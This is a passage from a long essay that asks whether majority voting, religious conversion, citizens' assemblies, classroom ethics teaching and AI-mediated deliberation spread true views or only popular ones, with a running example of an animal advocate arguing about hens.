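
Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. On average, about 56 voters are right. That number usually varies by about 5 either way, so it falls below the 51 needed for a majority only about one time in six. With 1,001 voters, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

But if each person is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate does even worse. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. On many factual questions, people can check past answers to see whether they tend to be right. Nobody has such a record for moral questions, and where nearly everyone benefits from a practice, their judgment of it could easily be worse than a coin toss.

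The calculation also depends on voters making their mistakes independently. If some of the 101 voters take their answer from one newspaper that is also right 55% of the time, each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority is right less often.

| Voters who follow the newspaper | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 11 | 73% |
| 21 | 58% |
| 41 | 55% |

When 41 people follow the newspaper and it is right, the correct side needs only 10 of the other 60 votes and is almost certain to get them. When the newspaper is wrong, the correct side needs 51 of those 60 and almost never gets them. The vote therefore almost always matches the newspaper's opinion, and the majority is no more likely to be right than any single voter.

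A shared upbringing, like a shared newspaper, can lead people to make the same mistakes. Adding more people from the same culture does little to correct a prejudice that the culture taught all of them. Someone who grew up elsewhere may be no wiser but is more likely to make different mistakes.

Debate can make people's mistakes less independent, because people who talk to each other hear the same arguments. Suppose discussion raises each person's chance of being right from 55% to 60%, but also leads 21 people to follow one impressive speaker. The majority would then be right about 71% of the time, compared with 84% if they had voted without talking, and about 98% if each person had reached 60% and still judged independently. Whether debate helps a majority therefore depends on whether people weigh the arguments for themselves or defer to whoever argues best.

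### Unequal access and motivated reasoning

Some speakers reach many more people than others. Ingber called the marketplace of ideas a "legitimizing myth" and argued that it favours groups that already hold power. The legal scholars Owen Fiss and Cass Sunstein, whom Goldman and Cox discuss, add that a market in speech already depends on the state, which creates the property rights behind it. The law that makes a television station private property also lets its owner turn advocates away. Joo notes that governments use antitrust law to correct some advantages in ordinary markets because they do not expect competition to survive without help.

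Even if everyone had equal time to speak, people would still often judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. In an experiment Ziva Kunda published in 1987, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while men showed no such difference. The advocate should expect a similar response from people who eat a lot of chicken.

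In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same bias. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to persuade others and to judge what they say. People produce reasons lazily and in favour of their own side, but are more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Two biased people can therefore reason well together, because each looks for the flaws the other has missed.

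Mercier and three colleagues tested part of this theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They asked people to solve logical problems and explain their answers. Later they showed participants one of their own explanations as if someone else had written it. Of those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected it, and they did so more often when their original answer had been wrong.

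Groups also do much better than individuals on some puzzles. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, students had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about what was on both sides. Only 9% of those working alone chose correctly, compared with 75% of the groups. But most people accept the puzzle's answer once someone explains it, and the participants had no stake in which answer was right, neither of which is true of a dispute about the moral importance of hens.

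Mercier and Sperber also expect discussion to work badly among people who already agree, since each person adds reasons for the shared view and nobody has a motive to criticize those reasons. Most audiences already agree with each other about farm animals. Most of the people who judge the debate between the advocate and her colleague will eat chicken themselves, so they will find the flaws in her argument more quickly than the flaws in his.

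## How Christianity spread before it had state power

Persuasion sometimes wins over a hostile audience. After Jesus died, in about the year 30, perhaps 20 people, most of them poor and uneducated, came to believe that he had risen from the dead. In *Inside the Conversion Tactics of the Early Christian Church*, the historian Bart Ehrman (2018) estimates that by 400 the Roman Empire had 30 million Christians, about half its population. For the first three centuries, Christians had no army and no share in government.

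Converts took on new values as well as a new God. Roman law let parents leave unwanted babies to die, and crowds watched people fight to the death for entertainment. Christians condemned both practices.

### Stark's arithmetic

Many scholars assumed that such growth needed either a miracle or mass conversions like those in the biblical book of Acts, where thousands of people join within months. The sociologist Rodney Stark argued in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that it needed neither. He supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. The year 350 is 31 decades later, so the total by then would be:

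1,000 × 1.4^31 ≈ 33.9 million

BibArch, a website on biblical archaeology, gives Stark's exact figure as 33,882,008 Christians, or 56.5% of an empire of 60 million. Growth of 40% a decade is only about 3.4% a year, so a congregation of 100 had to gain three or four people a year beyond replacing those who died or left.

Ehrman's estimates, summarised in Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* (2018), are lower than Stark's for the years 200 and 300.

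| Year | Stark's model | Share of 60 million | Ehrman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% | |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% | 160,000 |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% | 2.5 to 3.5 million |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56.5% | |

All these figures rest on guesses because, as Ehrman explains in *The Rate of Christian Growth*, no ancient source gives reliable statistics. Historians suppose that about 10% of the empire was Christian when the emperor Constantine converted in 312, but it could have been 5% or 15%. Keith Hopkins, a historian of Rome whose work Ehrman discusses, accepted Stark's rate as plausible. Ehrman stresses that this rate can only be an average, since real growth must have sped up and slowed down.

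Ehrman also doubts the starting figure of 1,000. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* he starts with 20 believers in the year 30 and finds that their number would have had to grow by 56% a decade to reach 6 million by 312. In an early draft of his book, the number quadruples every decade until the year 60 and then grows more slowly.

The growth rate does not depend much on how many Christians there were in 300. If there were only 3 million, Stark's initial 1,000 would have had to grow by 36% a decade instead of 40%. But small changes in the rate greatly change the total. At 30% a decade there would have been 3.4 million Christians in 350, and at 50% there would have been 288 million, nearly five times the population of the empire. Stark's model therefore shows that ordinary conversion could have produced millions of Christians by 300, but it is poor evidence of how many there were.

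Some independent evidence supports the general shape of Stark's curve. The classicist Roger Bagnall had estimated the growth of Christianity in Egypt by counting Christian names in surviving papyri, work Stark did not know of when he built his model. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin fitted a curve to Bagnall's data, and it was very close to Stark's.

### Friends, epidemics and families

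Stark thought people converted mainly because of whom they knew. He had earlier studied the first American members of the Unification Church, a new religion from Korea whose followers are often known as Moonies. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, retells the story. The first missionary, Young Oon Kim, arrived in 1959 and converted her landlady. Two of the landlady's friends joined next, followed by their husbands and some of the husbands' workmates. When Stark arrived, no stranger had ever joined the group.

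Converts to such groups usually say later that the beauty of the teachings drew them in, but Stark had met these converts earlier, when most still found the teachings odd. Mormon records show a similar pattern, with about one in a thousand knocks on a stranger's door leading to a conversion, compared with half of first meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Part of that gap must exist because people who agree to such a meeting are already interested.

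Stark also thought that two great epidemics, which struck the empire in 165 and 251, helped Christianity spread. He argued that Christians stayed to nurse the sick while many pagans fled. Even simple nursing, such as bringing water to people too weak to fetch it, may cut deaths by two-thirds. If 30% of pagans died but only 10% of Christians, the number of Christians per pagan would rise by 29%. Stark thought this ratio might almost double once grateful neighbours, and pagans who had lost their pagan friends, began to convert. One witness to this contrast was a Christian, but the emperor Julian, who wanted to revive paganism, complained in 362 that Christians supported the pagan poor as well as their own.

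Christianity also demanded that converts give up all other gods, whereas a Roman who began worshipping Apollo could go on worshipping Zeus. As Ehrman points out, paganism therefore lost every convert completely. Converts often came in groups, because the male head of a Roman household chose its religion. A missionary who won him over also gained his wife, children and slaves.

Large families may have helped, since Christians rejected abortion and birth control as well as infanticide. But to grow by 40% a decade through births alone, Christians would have had to raise nearly three times as many children as pagans in each 30-year generation. The Roman population held steady or grew slowly. Because so many people died young, even that took something like four to six births per woman, and Christian women can hardly have had three times as many.

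None of these explanations accounts for much of Christianity's growth on its own. Astral Codex Ten notes that the epidemics explain at most a fourfold increase. In Stark's model, that leaves a further increase of about 8,500-fold to explain. Stark also thought that Christian women converted many pagan husbands, but the historian Michele Salzman found few mixed marriages among 400 Roman aristocrats of the fourth century. In *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow?*, Ehrman says that specialists in early Christianity faulted Stark's reasoning and his uncritical use of ancient sources. Ehrman considers the calculations the best part of Stark's book.

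### How much of this was argument

In a radio interview carried by WYSU (2018), Ehrman said that early conversion was always voluntary and that there are no records of Christians forcing pagans to convert in those centuries. But some people may have converted voluntarily for reasons other than persuasion.

Christians did offer reasons to convert. According to Ehrman, the most effective were stories of miracles, which seemed to prove that the Christian God was stronger than any other. A shopkeeper in Alexandria who heard that Jesus had risen from the dead could ask who had seen it and refuse to believe it, but he had almost no way to check the story, and no way to check the promise of heaven or the threat of hell. Ehrman suspects that most people converted only after long conversations and debates, but he admits this is hard to show, because the ancient accounts are full of people who convert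 on the spot.

A convert's wife, children and slaves may have heard no argument for Christianity. It is harder to say whether kindness counts as persuasion. A pagan whose Christian neighbours nursed him through a fever learned something true about how Christians lived. That was relevant to whether their values were good, but not to whether Jesus had risen.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the early Christians succeeded largely because they were unusually good. If kind people make friends more easily, and values spread between friends, then kind values have some advantage over cruel ones. That would be a limited kind of asymmetric technique, because pleasant people can hold almost any doctrine. One recruit to the Moonies told Stark that, before he joined, he had been puzzled that such nice people could get so worked up about "some guy in Korea".

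Much of Christian morality probably spread along with the rest of the religion. Someone who converted because of a miracle story would then learn that he must not abandon an unwanted baby, even if nobody had argued for the rule. Similarly, people might join the animal advocate's group for the company and give up chicken because everyone else there had. She would have spread her values without force, but the size of the group would not be evidence that she was right about hens.

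### Constantine and Theodosius

The year after his conversion, Constantine agreed with his co-emperor Licinius to let Christians worship freely and to return property they had lost under persecution. According to the magazine Christian History, he did not want to impose his faith. But he gave the church money and privileges. He also had his sons brought up as Christians, which Ehrman thinks was possibly his greatest service to the religion.

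The emperor Theodosius went much further. In 380 he declared one form of Christianity the official religion, and in 391 and 392 he banned pagan sacrifice and closed the temples to worshippers. Historians disagree about how strictly officials enforced these laws.

Stark's growth curve for Christianity runs to 350, so it includes nearly four decades of imperial favour after Constantine's conversion in 312. His model gives about 9.4 million Christians in 312, or 16% of the empire, and a further 24.5 million by 350. Ehrman's estimates are lower, with only about 5% of the empire Christian in 300. Conversion without state help had produced a substantial minority that was still far from a majority.

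Historians disagree about what would have happened without Constantine. Ehrman used to think the emperor's conversion explained Christianity's triumph, but now believes the religion might well have succeeded anyway, because it was already growing so fast. Ramsay MacMullen, in *Christianizing the Roman Empire* (1984), put more weight on the material rewards that came with imperial favour and on the coercion that followed.

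The growth rates do not settle how much imperial favour sped up conversion. Ehrman's figures imply that Christianity grew about 34% a decade in the third century and 26% in the fourth, when there were fewer pagans left to convert. Turchin plotted the share of Christians among high officials between 324 and 455 and found that it continued the curve he had fitted to the earlier Egyptian names. If imperial favour had greatly sped up conversion, one might expect the curve to bend sharply after 312.

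But emperors chose their officials, so the figures partly reflect whom they wanted to promote. Imperial favour may also have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed. Nor can we tell from a smooth curve why people converted. Turchin reports curves of the same shape and similar growth rates for conversion to Islam in Iran and Spain, where Muslims already ruled.

### Islam after the Arab conquests

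Arab armies took about 20 years to conquer Iran in the middle of the seventh century. The historian Richard Bulliet estimated when Iranians became Muslims by using family trees in medieval biographical dictionaries, which give clues to when each family converted. He found that conversion was gradual and limited until 750, then increased rapidly. By about 950, 80% or more of Iranians were Muslim, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Conversion ii. Of Iranians to Islam*.

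The dictionaries mostly covered townspeople. According to *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity*, Bulliet concluded in 2005 that his dates for Iran might need to be as much as a century later to allow for slower conversion in the countryside. Carlson's *When did the Middle East become Muslim?* (2018) argues that historians still overestimate the pace of conversion across the Middle East as a whole, because surviving texts largely ignore farmers. Sahner's *How did the Christian Middle East become predominantly Muslim?* dates the Muslim majority to the twelfth century in Syria and Palestine, and possibly as late as the fourteenth in Egypt.

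Sahner considers forced conversion fairly uncommon and gives more weight to intermarriage, political loyalty and economic self-interest. Non-Muslims paid special taxes, and the whole town of Qazvin supposedly converted to avoid one. Some Muslim rulers discouraged conversion because it cost them revenue. In Central Asia, the governor Qutayba ibn Muslim offered two dirhams to anyone who attended Friday prayers. Many of his converts gave up Islam as soon as the army left.

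People converted slowly after conquest, but conquest let rulers reward conversion for centuries. It also made conversion hard to reverse. Islamic law came to treat leaving the faith as a capital offence, so converts could not openly reconsider their new religion.

### Soviet atheism

The Soviet government tried to spread atheism faster. It destroyed churches, killed or imprisoned clergy, and taught atheism in schools, where some children had to try to convert a relative for homework (Froese, 2004, *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia*). The League of Militant Atheists, which led the campaign, also manipulated villagers by telling them that kissing icons was spreading syphilis.

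Emelian Yaroslavsky, the head of the League, added a question about religion to the 1937 census to show how much the League had achieved. Just over 56% of people said they were believers, even though it was dangerous to say so. Officials abandoned the analysis, and no later Soviet census asked the question. Still, nearly everyone there had been religious in 1900, so the campaign had changed what a great many people believed, or at least what they would admit.

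Those gains did not last. *After Atheism* (Froese, 2004) reports that the share of Russians with a religious affiliation rose from 49% in 1970 to 66% in 1995, while the share of atheists fell from 23% to 5%. These figures come from an encyclopedia that relies on surveys by churches and religious workers. *Russia's Journey from Orthodoxy to Atheism, and Back Again* (Zubovich) reports that about two-thirds of Russians claimed no affiliation in 1991, and that 71% now call themselves Orthodox. The two sources differ on how religious Russia was at the end of the Soviet period, but both show a revival. Some Russians who call themselves Orthodox may be describing their nationality more than their beliefs.

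Froese argues that atheism grew stale because it relied on official support and never had to win people over. Mill would have expected this of a doctrine without opponents. In *Dreams of Secularization*, Froese (2008) adds that repression could also strengthen faith by making believers feel wronged. But free debate does not fully explain the religious revival. Many of the post-Soviet governments favoured particular religions, and across the 15 former Soviet republics Froese found no sign that religion grew faster where more faiths competed.

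### Chiefs and missionaries in the Pacific

The Roman, Islamic and Soviet cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered. In *Christianity spread faster in small, politically structured societies*, Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2018) instead compared 70 Austronesian cultures, with related languages and homelands stretching from Madagascar to the Pacific. They measured how long it took half of each culture to convert, using conversions between 1668 and 1950. It typically took less than 30 years, though it took a year or less in some cultures and up to 205 years in others.

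Neighbouring islands with a common ancestry may convert for the same reasons, so they are not fully independent cases. The researchers adjusted for this, for each culture's isolation, and for the date missionaries arrived. Cultures with political leaders and small populations converted fastest. Social inequality had no reliable effect, which counts against the theory that Christianity spread in the Pacific by appealing to the poor and powerless.

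In the Pacific, missionaries often converted the chiefs, who then spread the religion among their people. This resembles conversion in Roman households, but on a larger scale. One man might hear the arguments and accept them, while everyone under him had reasons to follow that had little to do with the arguments. The comparison is loose, however, because many of these missionaries came from powerful countries with ships and goods that islanders wanted, which made their position more like that of Christians after Constantine than before him.

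### Wide spread as evidence of truth

Early Christianity shows that people can spread demanding values to millions of others without conquering anyone. Mormonism grew at about the rate Stark estimated for early Christianity between 1880 and 1980, helped by large families. Buddhism won followers across much of Asia, often without conquest. But these religions contradict each other about whether there is a creator and what happens after death, so at least some of them spread widely while being wrong about important things.

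Even if half a country joined the animal advocate's movement, its size would therefore be weak evidence that she was right. She would learn more from finding out why people had joined. Converts who had studied the evidence on hens and heard the farmers' reply would be stronger evidence than a larger number who had followed their friends.

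## Ireland's Citizens' Assembly and other tests of organised deliberation

Many early Christians converted because of a friend, a miracle story or the head of their household. A citizens' assembly is meant to give arguments more influence. Organisers choose ordinary people more or less at random, have them listen to experts and campaigners, and give them time to talk before they vote. In 2016 and 2017 Ireland used one to consider whether to lift its constitutional ban on abortion.

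### Ninety-nine citizens and the Eighth Amendment

Irish voters had approved the abortion ban in 1983 by 66.9% to 33.1% (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020, *The death of conservative Ireland?*). The ban was the Eighth Amendment, which recognised the right to life of the unborn, and only another referendum could remove it. In 2016 a new minority government needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who wanted the amendment repealed, and it made abortion the first topic for a new Citizens' Assembly.

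RED C, a market research company, recruited 99 members for the Citizens' Assembly by knocking on doors until it had filled quotas for sex, age, social class and region. According to the Assembly's *Selection of members*, recruiters excluded anyone who had campaigned on one of its topics or intended to. Members received no fee, and many dropped out. RED C replaced 53, including 20 who had never attended a meeting. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the Assembly, stopped admitting replacements after the February 2017 meeting because newcomers would have missed too much of the material on abortion.

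Laffoy told a committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, that over five weekends members heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups, and six women whose decisions in a crisis pregnancy had been affected by the amendment (2017). She chose experts she considered impartial, except on ethics, where members heard both pro-life and pro-choice arguments.

Members then talked at tables of seven or eight, each with a facilitator who tried to give everyone an equal chance to speak. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation*, report that most members felt free to give their views and thought others respected them. They were less sure that nobody had dominated the discussion.

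In April 2017 the members voted by secret ballot. They decided by 79 to 12 that the constitution should not keep the ban in full. They then voted 50 to 39 to replace it rather than delete it, and 51 to 38 for a replacement that would leave abortion law to parliament. In a further vote, 64% wanted abortion to be legal without restriction as to reasons.

The referendum followed in May 2018. The official result in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018* was 1,429,981 votes for replacing the ban and 723,632 against, or 66.4% in favour. An exit poll by RTÉ, the Irish state broadcaster, also asked voters about particular circumstances, which allows a rough comparison.

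| | Assembly members, April 2017 | Voters, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the constitutional ban | 87% | 66% |
| Allow abortion after rape | 89% | 73% |
| Allow it for a fatal foetal abnormality | 89% | 71% |
| Allow it whatever the reason | 64% | 52% |

The Assembly was more liberal than the voters on every question, by 12 to 21 percentage points, though the questions were not quite the same. On the last one, RTÉ asked about abortion on request up to 12 weeks, whereas Assembly members could choose different time limits or none.

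### Selection, social change and discussion

The members may have been unusually liberal before they heard any arguments. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) found that most of them favoured liberalisation from the start, though a fair number were undecided. The Assembly as a whole then became more liberal over the five weekends.

A national survey in early 2017 found that 62% of the public wanted to repeal the amendment. A random group of 91 people would usually include about 56 supporters, give or take about 5. The 79 votes against keeping the ban in full are far more than chance would explain. Wording may explain some of the gap, because a member could vote against keeping the ban in full and still want a milder one. Farrell and colleagues also suspect that some opponents of abortion declined to join. Recruiters told people what they would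 discuss, at a time when newspapers and broadcasters were covering the campaign for repeal heavily.

Irish society had also been changing for decades. Weekly attendance at Mass fell from 90% in 1973 to 30% in the 2018 exit poll. Elkink and colleagues found that 87% of voters under 25 supported the change, compared with 30% of those over 75. Three-quarters of voters told RTÉ that they had always known how they would vote, while 12% said they had decided during the campaign and only 1% after the Citizens' Assembly. People may misremember when they decided, but the error would have to be very large for a majority to have decided after the Assembly.

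Elkink and colleagues asked voters three factual questions about the Assembly and found that each correct answer went with about 40% higher odds of voting Yes, even after they allowed for age, religion, party and attitude to abortion. This may not mean that learning about the Assembly won people over. One question was whether the Assembly had included only citizens who favoured repeal. It had not, but people who opposed repeal had more reason to suspect that it had, so their wrong answers may be more a result of their opposition than a reason they voted No.

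The Assembly may have influenced politicians more than voters. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, argue that it helped politicians agree on the form of the change and put abortion on request on the political agenda, when large majorities of the public had opposed it. Doyle and Walsh do not think the Assembly supplied the basic impetus for reform. Both had served on its expert advisory group, so they had no obvious reason to play down its importance.

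The fate of other proposals supports their view. The Assembly and an earlier body, the Constitutional Convention, made 28 recommendations for amending the constitution, and only three led to amendments. Campaigners had already built up pressure for change on all three issues. The Convention voted by 50% to 47% to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, but 73% of voters rejected the idea.

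### The influence of organisers and experts

The people who run an assembly can influence its result even if every member reasons carefully, because they choose the questions, their order, and the speakers the members hear. In Ireland, campaigners on both sides complained about these decisions. The Pro Life Campaign called the Assembly a "farce" that had abandoned any pretence of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*.

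The Abortion Rights Campaign liked most of the result but objected to the vote to replace the ban instead of deleting it. The campaign's *What actually happened at the Citizens’ Assembly?* blamed that vote on too much reliance on one legal expert. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that some members attributed their votes to Laffoy's advice, and that she refused to rerun the ballot. The vote to replace the ban passed by 11 votes, so six people changing sides would have reversed it.

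Deferring to a judge on a point of constitutional law is often sensible. But members who defer to the same person add little evidence that the person is right, like the voters in the earlier example who follow one newspaper.

Experts can also affect what a group thinks the question is. *Abortion and the Citizens' Assembly* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2018) criticised the Assembly for spending a long time on abstract legal questions about the foetus and leaving access to abortion, such as where and from whom a woman could get one, to a list of extra recommendations. Access later became the main dispute when parliament debated the new law. Laffoy told the parliamentary committee that the members themselves had asked for recommendations on these wider issues.

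Laffoy thought the recommendations were legitimate because the process had been thorough. Anyone who thought the process was one-sided had less reason to accept them, but could still vote against the change in the referendum.

### Group polarisation and America in One Room

Discussion can also change people's views for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments. Sunstein (1999) argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* that, after a discussion, a group tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. People who oppose a minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after discussing it with each other. Members of the minority may give way because they want the others to accept them. Everyone also hears more arguments for the majority's view, since more people hold it.

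The Irish Assembly began with a liberal majority and became more liberal, which fits both Sunstein's theory and the possibility that members learned something. Farrell and colleagues mention a Finnish experiment in which like-minded groups discussed immigration. The groups did not systematically polarise, and people who had opposed immigration became more permissive.

To separate the effect of deliberation from a general change in opinion, researchers need a similar group of people who do not deliberate. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss five major national issues, including immigration and health care. The event, called America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey people, give them information and moderated discussion, and then survey them again. A control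 group answered the same questions before and after the weekend but did not take part.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that participants' views on policy became much less polarised and their hostility towards the other party fell sharply. The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused these changes, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing material or the pleasure of meeting people from the other side.

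Sunstein (2000) had already accepted in *Deliberative Trouble?* that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise. He attributed this to their unusual setting, in which organisers present material on each issue. If he is right, the advocate for animals should not expect the same result when arguing in the canteen, where most people eat chicken and no organiser provides balanced material.

The changes in policy views seem not to have lasted. The educational website PolicyEd describes them as short-run effects, and one of the discussion questions in its *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) is why people "ultimately went back to their old views". *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups again about a year after the event. It found significant differences between them in both voting intentions and actual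 votes, which it attributes to an increase in political engagement. Participants who went home to the same friends and news sources may have kept the habit of following politics but lost some of the opinions they had formed in Dallas.

Even a lasting change in views need not be an improvement. Sunstein asked why anyone should expect deliberation to improve views if it pushes groups towards whatever they already favoured. A similar question arises when it brings opponents closer together. If the advocate is right about hens, a discussion that moved her and her colleague to a midpoint would make his view more accurate and hers less so.

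### Students, meat and a change in conduct

People may tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without changing what they do, so the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked at what students bought to eat. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article on its topic, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

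Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity, according to UC Riverside (2020), where the study took place. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

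This is good evidence that a short course of reading and discussion can change moral opinions and, to a smaller extent, behaviour. The charity group rules out a change in the menu or the season as the explanation. But the receipts covered only campus restaurants, so some students may have eaten their meat elsewhere instead. Students may also have answered the questionnaire to please their teachers, though this is a less likely reason for buying a different lunch several days later.

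Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the exercise with 730 students in three classes. All of them read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it in small groups. Half also watched a campaign video with footage from factory farms, so they were responding to more than his argument. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, students came to view factory farming more negatively, pledged to eat less meat, and bought less of it. Every student studied meat ethics, so the experiment had no untaught group like the one in the first study.

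A separate trial by Jalil and colleagues also found that students bought less meat after a class. According to The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, the researchers randomly chose some classes to hear a 50-minute lecture on food and climate change, while others heard one on an unrelated topic. They analysed 49,301 meal purchases. This trial is weaker evidence that argument changes values, because the lecture also covered the health benefits of eating less meat, and students may have cut down for their own health.

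Cokelet, quoted in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, concluded that reason can be "in the driver's seat for some people", but most of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. The researchers had also chosen the topic partly because they expected students' opinions on it to be unstable. Views on abortion, which most Irish voters said they had held for years, would probably be harder to change.

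The researchers also chose meat as the topic because most philosophers who write about it think the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. If those philosophers are right, the classes made the students' views more accurate. But the researchers did not give another group an equally skilful defence of eating meat. If such a class had raised meat purchases by seven points, teaching would be a powerful way to spread either view and would not favour the true one.

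### The Habermas Machine and its successors

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are expensive and need skilled facilitators. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Unlike AI systems that argue for one side, it is designed to find a statement that a whole group can accept.

In one form of AI mediation, each member of a group writes down an opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The system shows the group a statement with wide predicted support, the members write criticisms, and the system revises the statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

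*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the other results. Groups were less divided after the process than before, so at least some people had changed their views. Revised statements won more approval than first drafts. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms the system gave minorities more than their share. This would be a fault in a poll, which should count everyone equally, but Mill would have wanted the group to give unpopular objections extra attention.

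People may endorse a statement because it is right or because it is too vague to object to, and a model that predicts endorsement cannot directly distinguish the two cases. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related criticism by Volpe (2025), who argued that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández, also in 2025, pointed out that designers build their own idea of good deliberation into the system when they choose its goal, training data and way of combining opinions. In Ireland the chair made comparable choices in public, so critics could identify her as the person responsible.

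Some other systems try to show the range of opinion rather than produce a single agreed statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which has people vote on one another's statements and groups the voters by how they voted to show where they disagree. It also cites 2025 work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. These methods would give the advocate and her colleague a more accurate picture of their dispute over chickens, but neither is designed to settle who is right.

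People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which 1,850 Germans considered the use of AI for various tasks in a deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, and sceptics of AI were especially reluctant. The study measured only their expectations, because it did not show them anything an AI mediator had written. If sceptics stay away in practice, an assembly run with AI could have the same self-selection problem that Farrell and colleagues suspected in Ireland.

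*Habermolt* addresses another limit on participation. An AI mediator can combine the opinions of thousands of people, but each of them still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes that people delegate this work to AI representatives that deliberate for them. The advocate's colleague could then have his opinion of chicken farming included in a group statement without ever hearing her reply. That might produce a fair compromise between their present views, but it would give him no occasion to change his.

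## The dispute over fighting fair when opponents do not

A citizens' assembly has organisers who can correct a speaker who lies and quieten one who bullies, but most public debate does not. If the animal advocate keeps to the evidence and a spokesman for the farmers invents a study, she has to decide whether to stay with the evidence or invent a study herself. The blogger Scott Alexander has written about this choice several times since 2014.

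### Rules that bind people who are right

Alexander's *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) is a reply to a critic he calls Andrew Cord. Cord, a social justice activist, had mocked him for debating bad opinions with statistics and for attacking false figures that helped a good cause. Cord saw politics as a war in which both sides use every weapon they have, and he thought holding back does nothing to make the enemy hold back. Alexander took this to mean that if a fight matters enough, you should lie, insult people and silence them.

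Alexander first replied by applying Cord's reasoning to Cord himself. Alexander believed that lying in public debate damages society, so by that reasoning he could spread malicious lies about Cord until nobody would listen to him. The same reasoning would also permit assassinations, since a few might do more for the cause than lies. Almost everyone rejects assassination, even of people they think are doing great harm, and so already accepts some limits on how to fight for a just cause.

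Alexander then tried to explain where such limits come from. Suppose Catholics and Protestants each think the other side deserves to die. They kill each other until both are worse off, and then agree to stop. Each side then outlaws the other's worship whenever it holds power, until they agree to stop that too. He saw a norm against malicious lies as another such truce. No government could enforce it, but he thought it could survive if people sought out honest company, shut out those who cheated, and kept up the habits they had inherited. In the First World War, for example, English and German soldiers celebrated Christmas together without any authority arranging it.

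Alexander writes in the essay that when he was young, he thought transgender people were making it up or looking for attention. He later decided that he had been badly mistaken. But because he had also thought it wrong to harass people, he had left them alone and objected when others harassed them, so his mistake had done little damage. Similarly, if the advocate is wrong about hens, years of honest argument will have harmed farmers much less than years of lies about them would have.

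Alexander also claimed that the gentler side tends to win, citing the early Christians, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. This is weak evidence, because people mostly remember the peaceful movements that succeeded. He also cited Aung San Suu Kyi, who opposed Burma's military rulers without violence, but in 2021 the army overthrew the government she led and imprisoned her. Alexander conceded that nonviolence did little for Jews under the Nazis, and that his approach needs a society that already has some norms of decency.

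### Weapons that work better for whoever is right

In 2014 Alexander defended fair fighting as a truce. Three years later, in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, he argued that it also gives an advantage to whoever is right. He called violence a symmetric weapon because it works as well for the side that is wrong as for the side that is right. Rhetoric is symmetric too, since it served both Martin Luther King and Hitler, and so are documentaries. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos. He thought that with such weapons the right side would win only by coincidence, about half the time.

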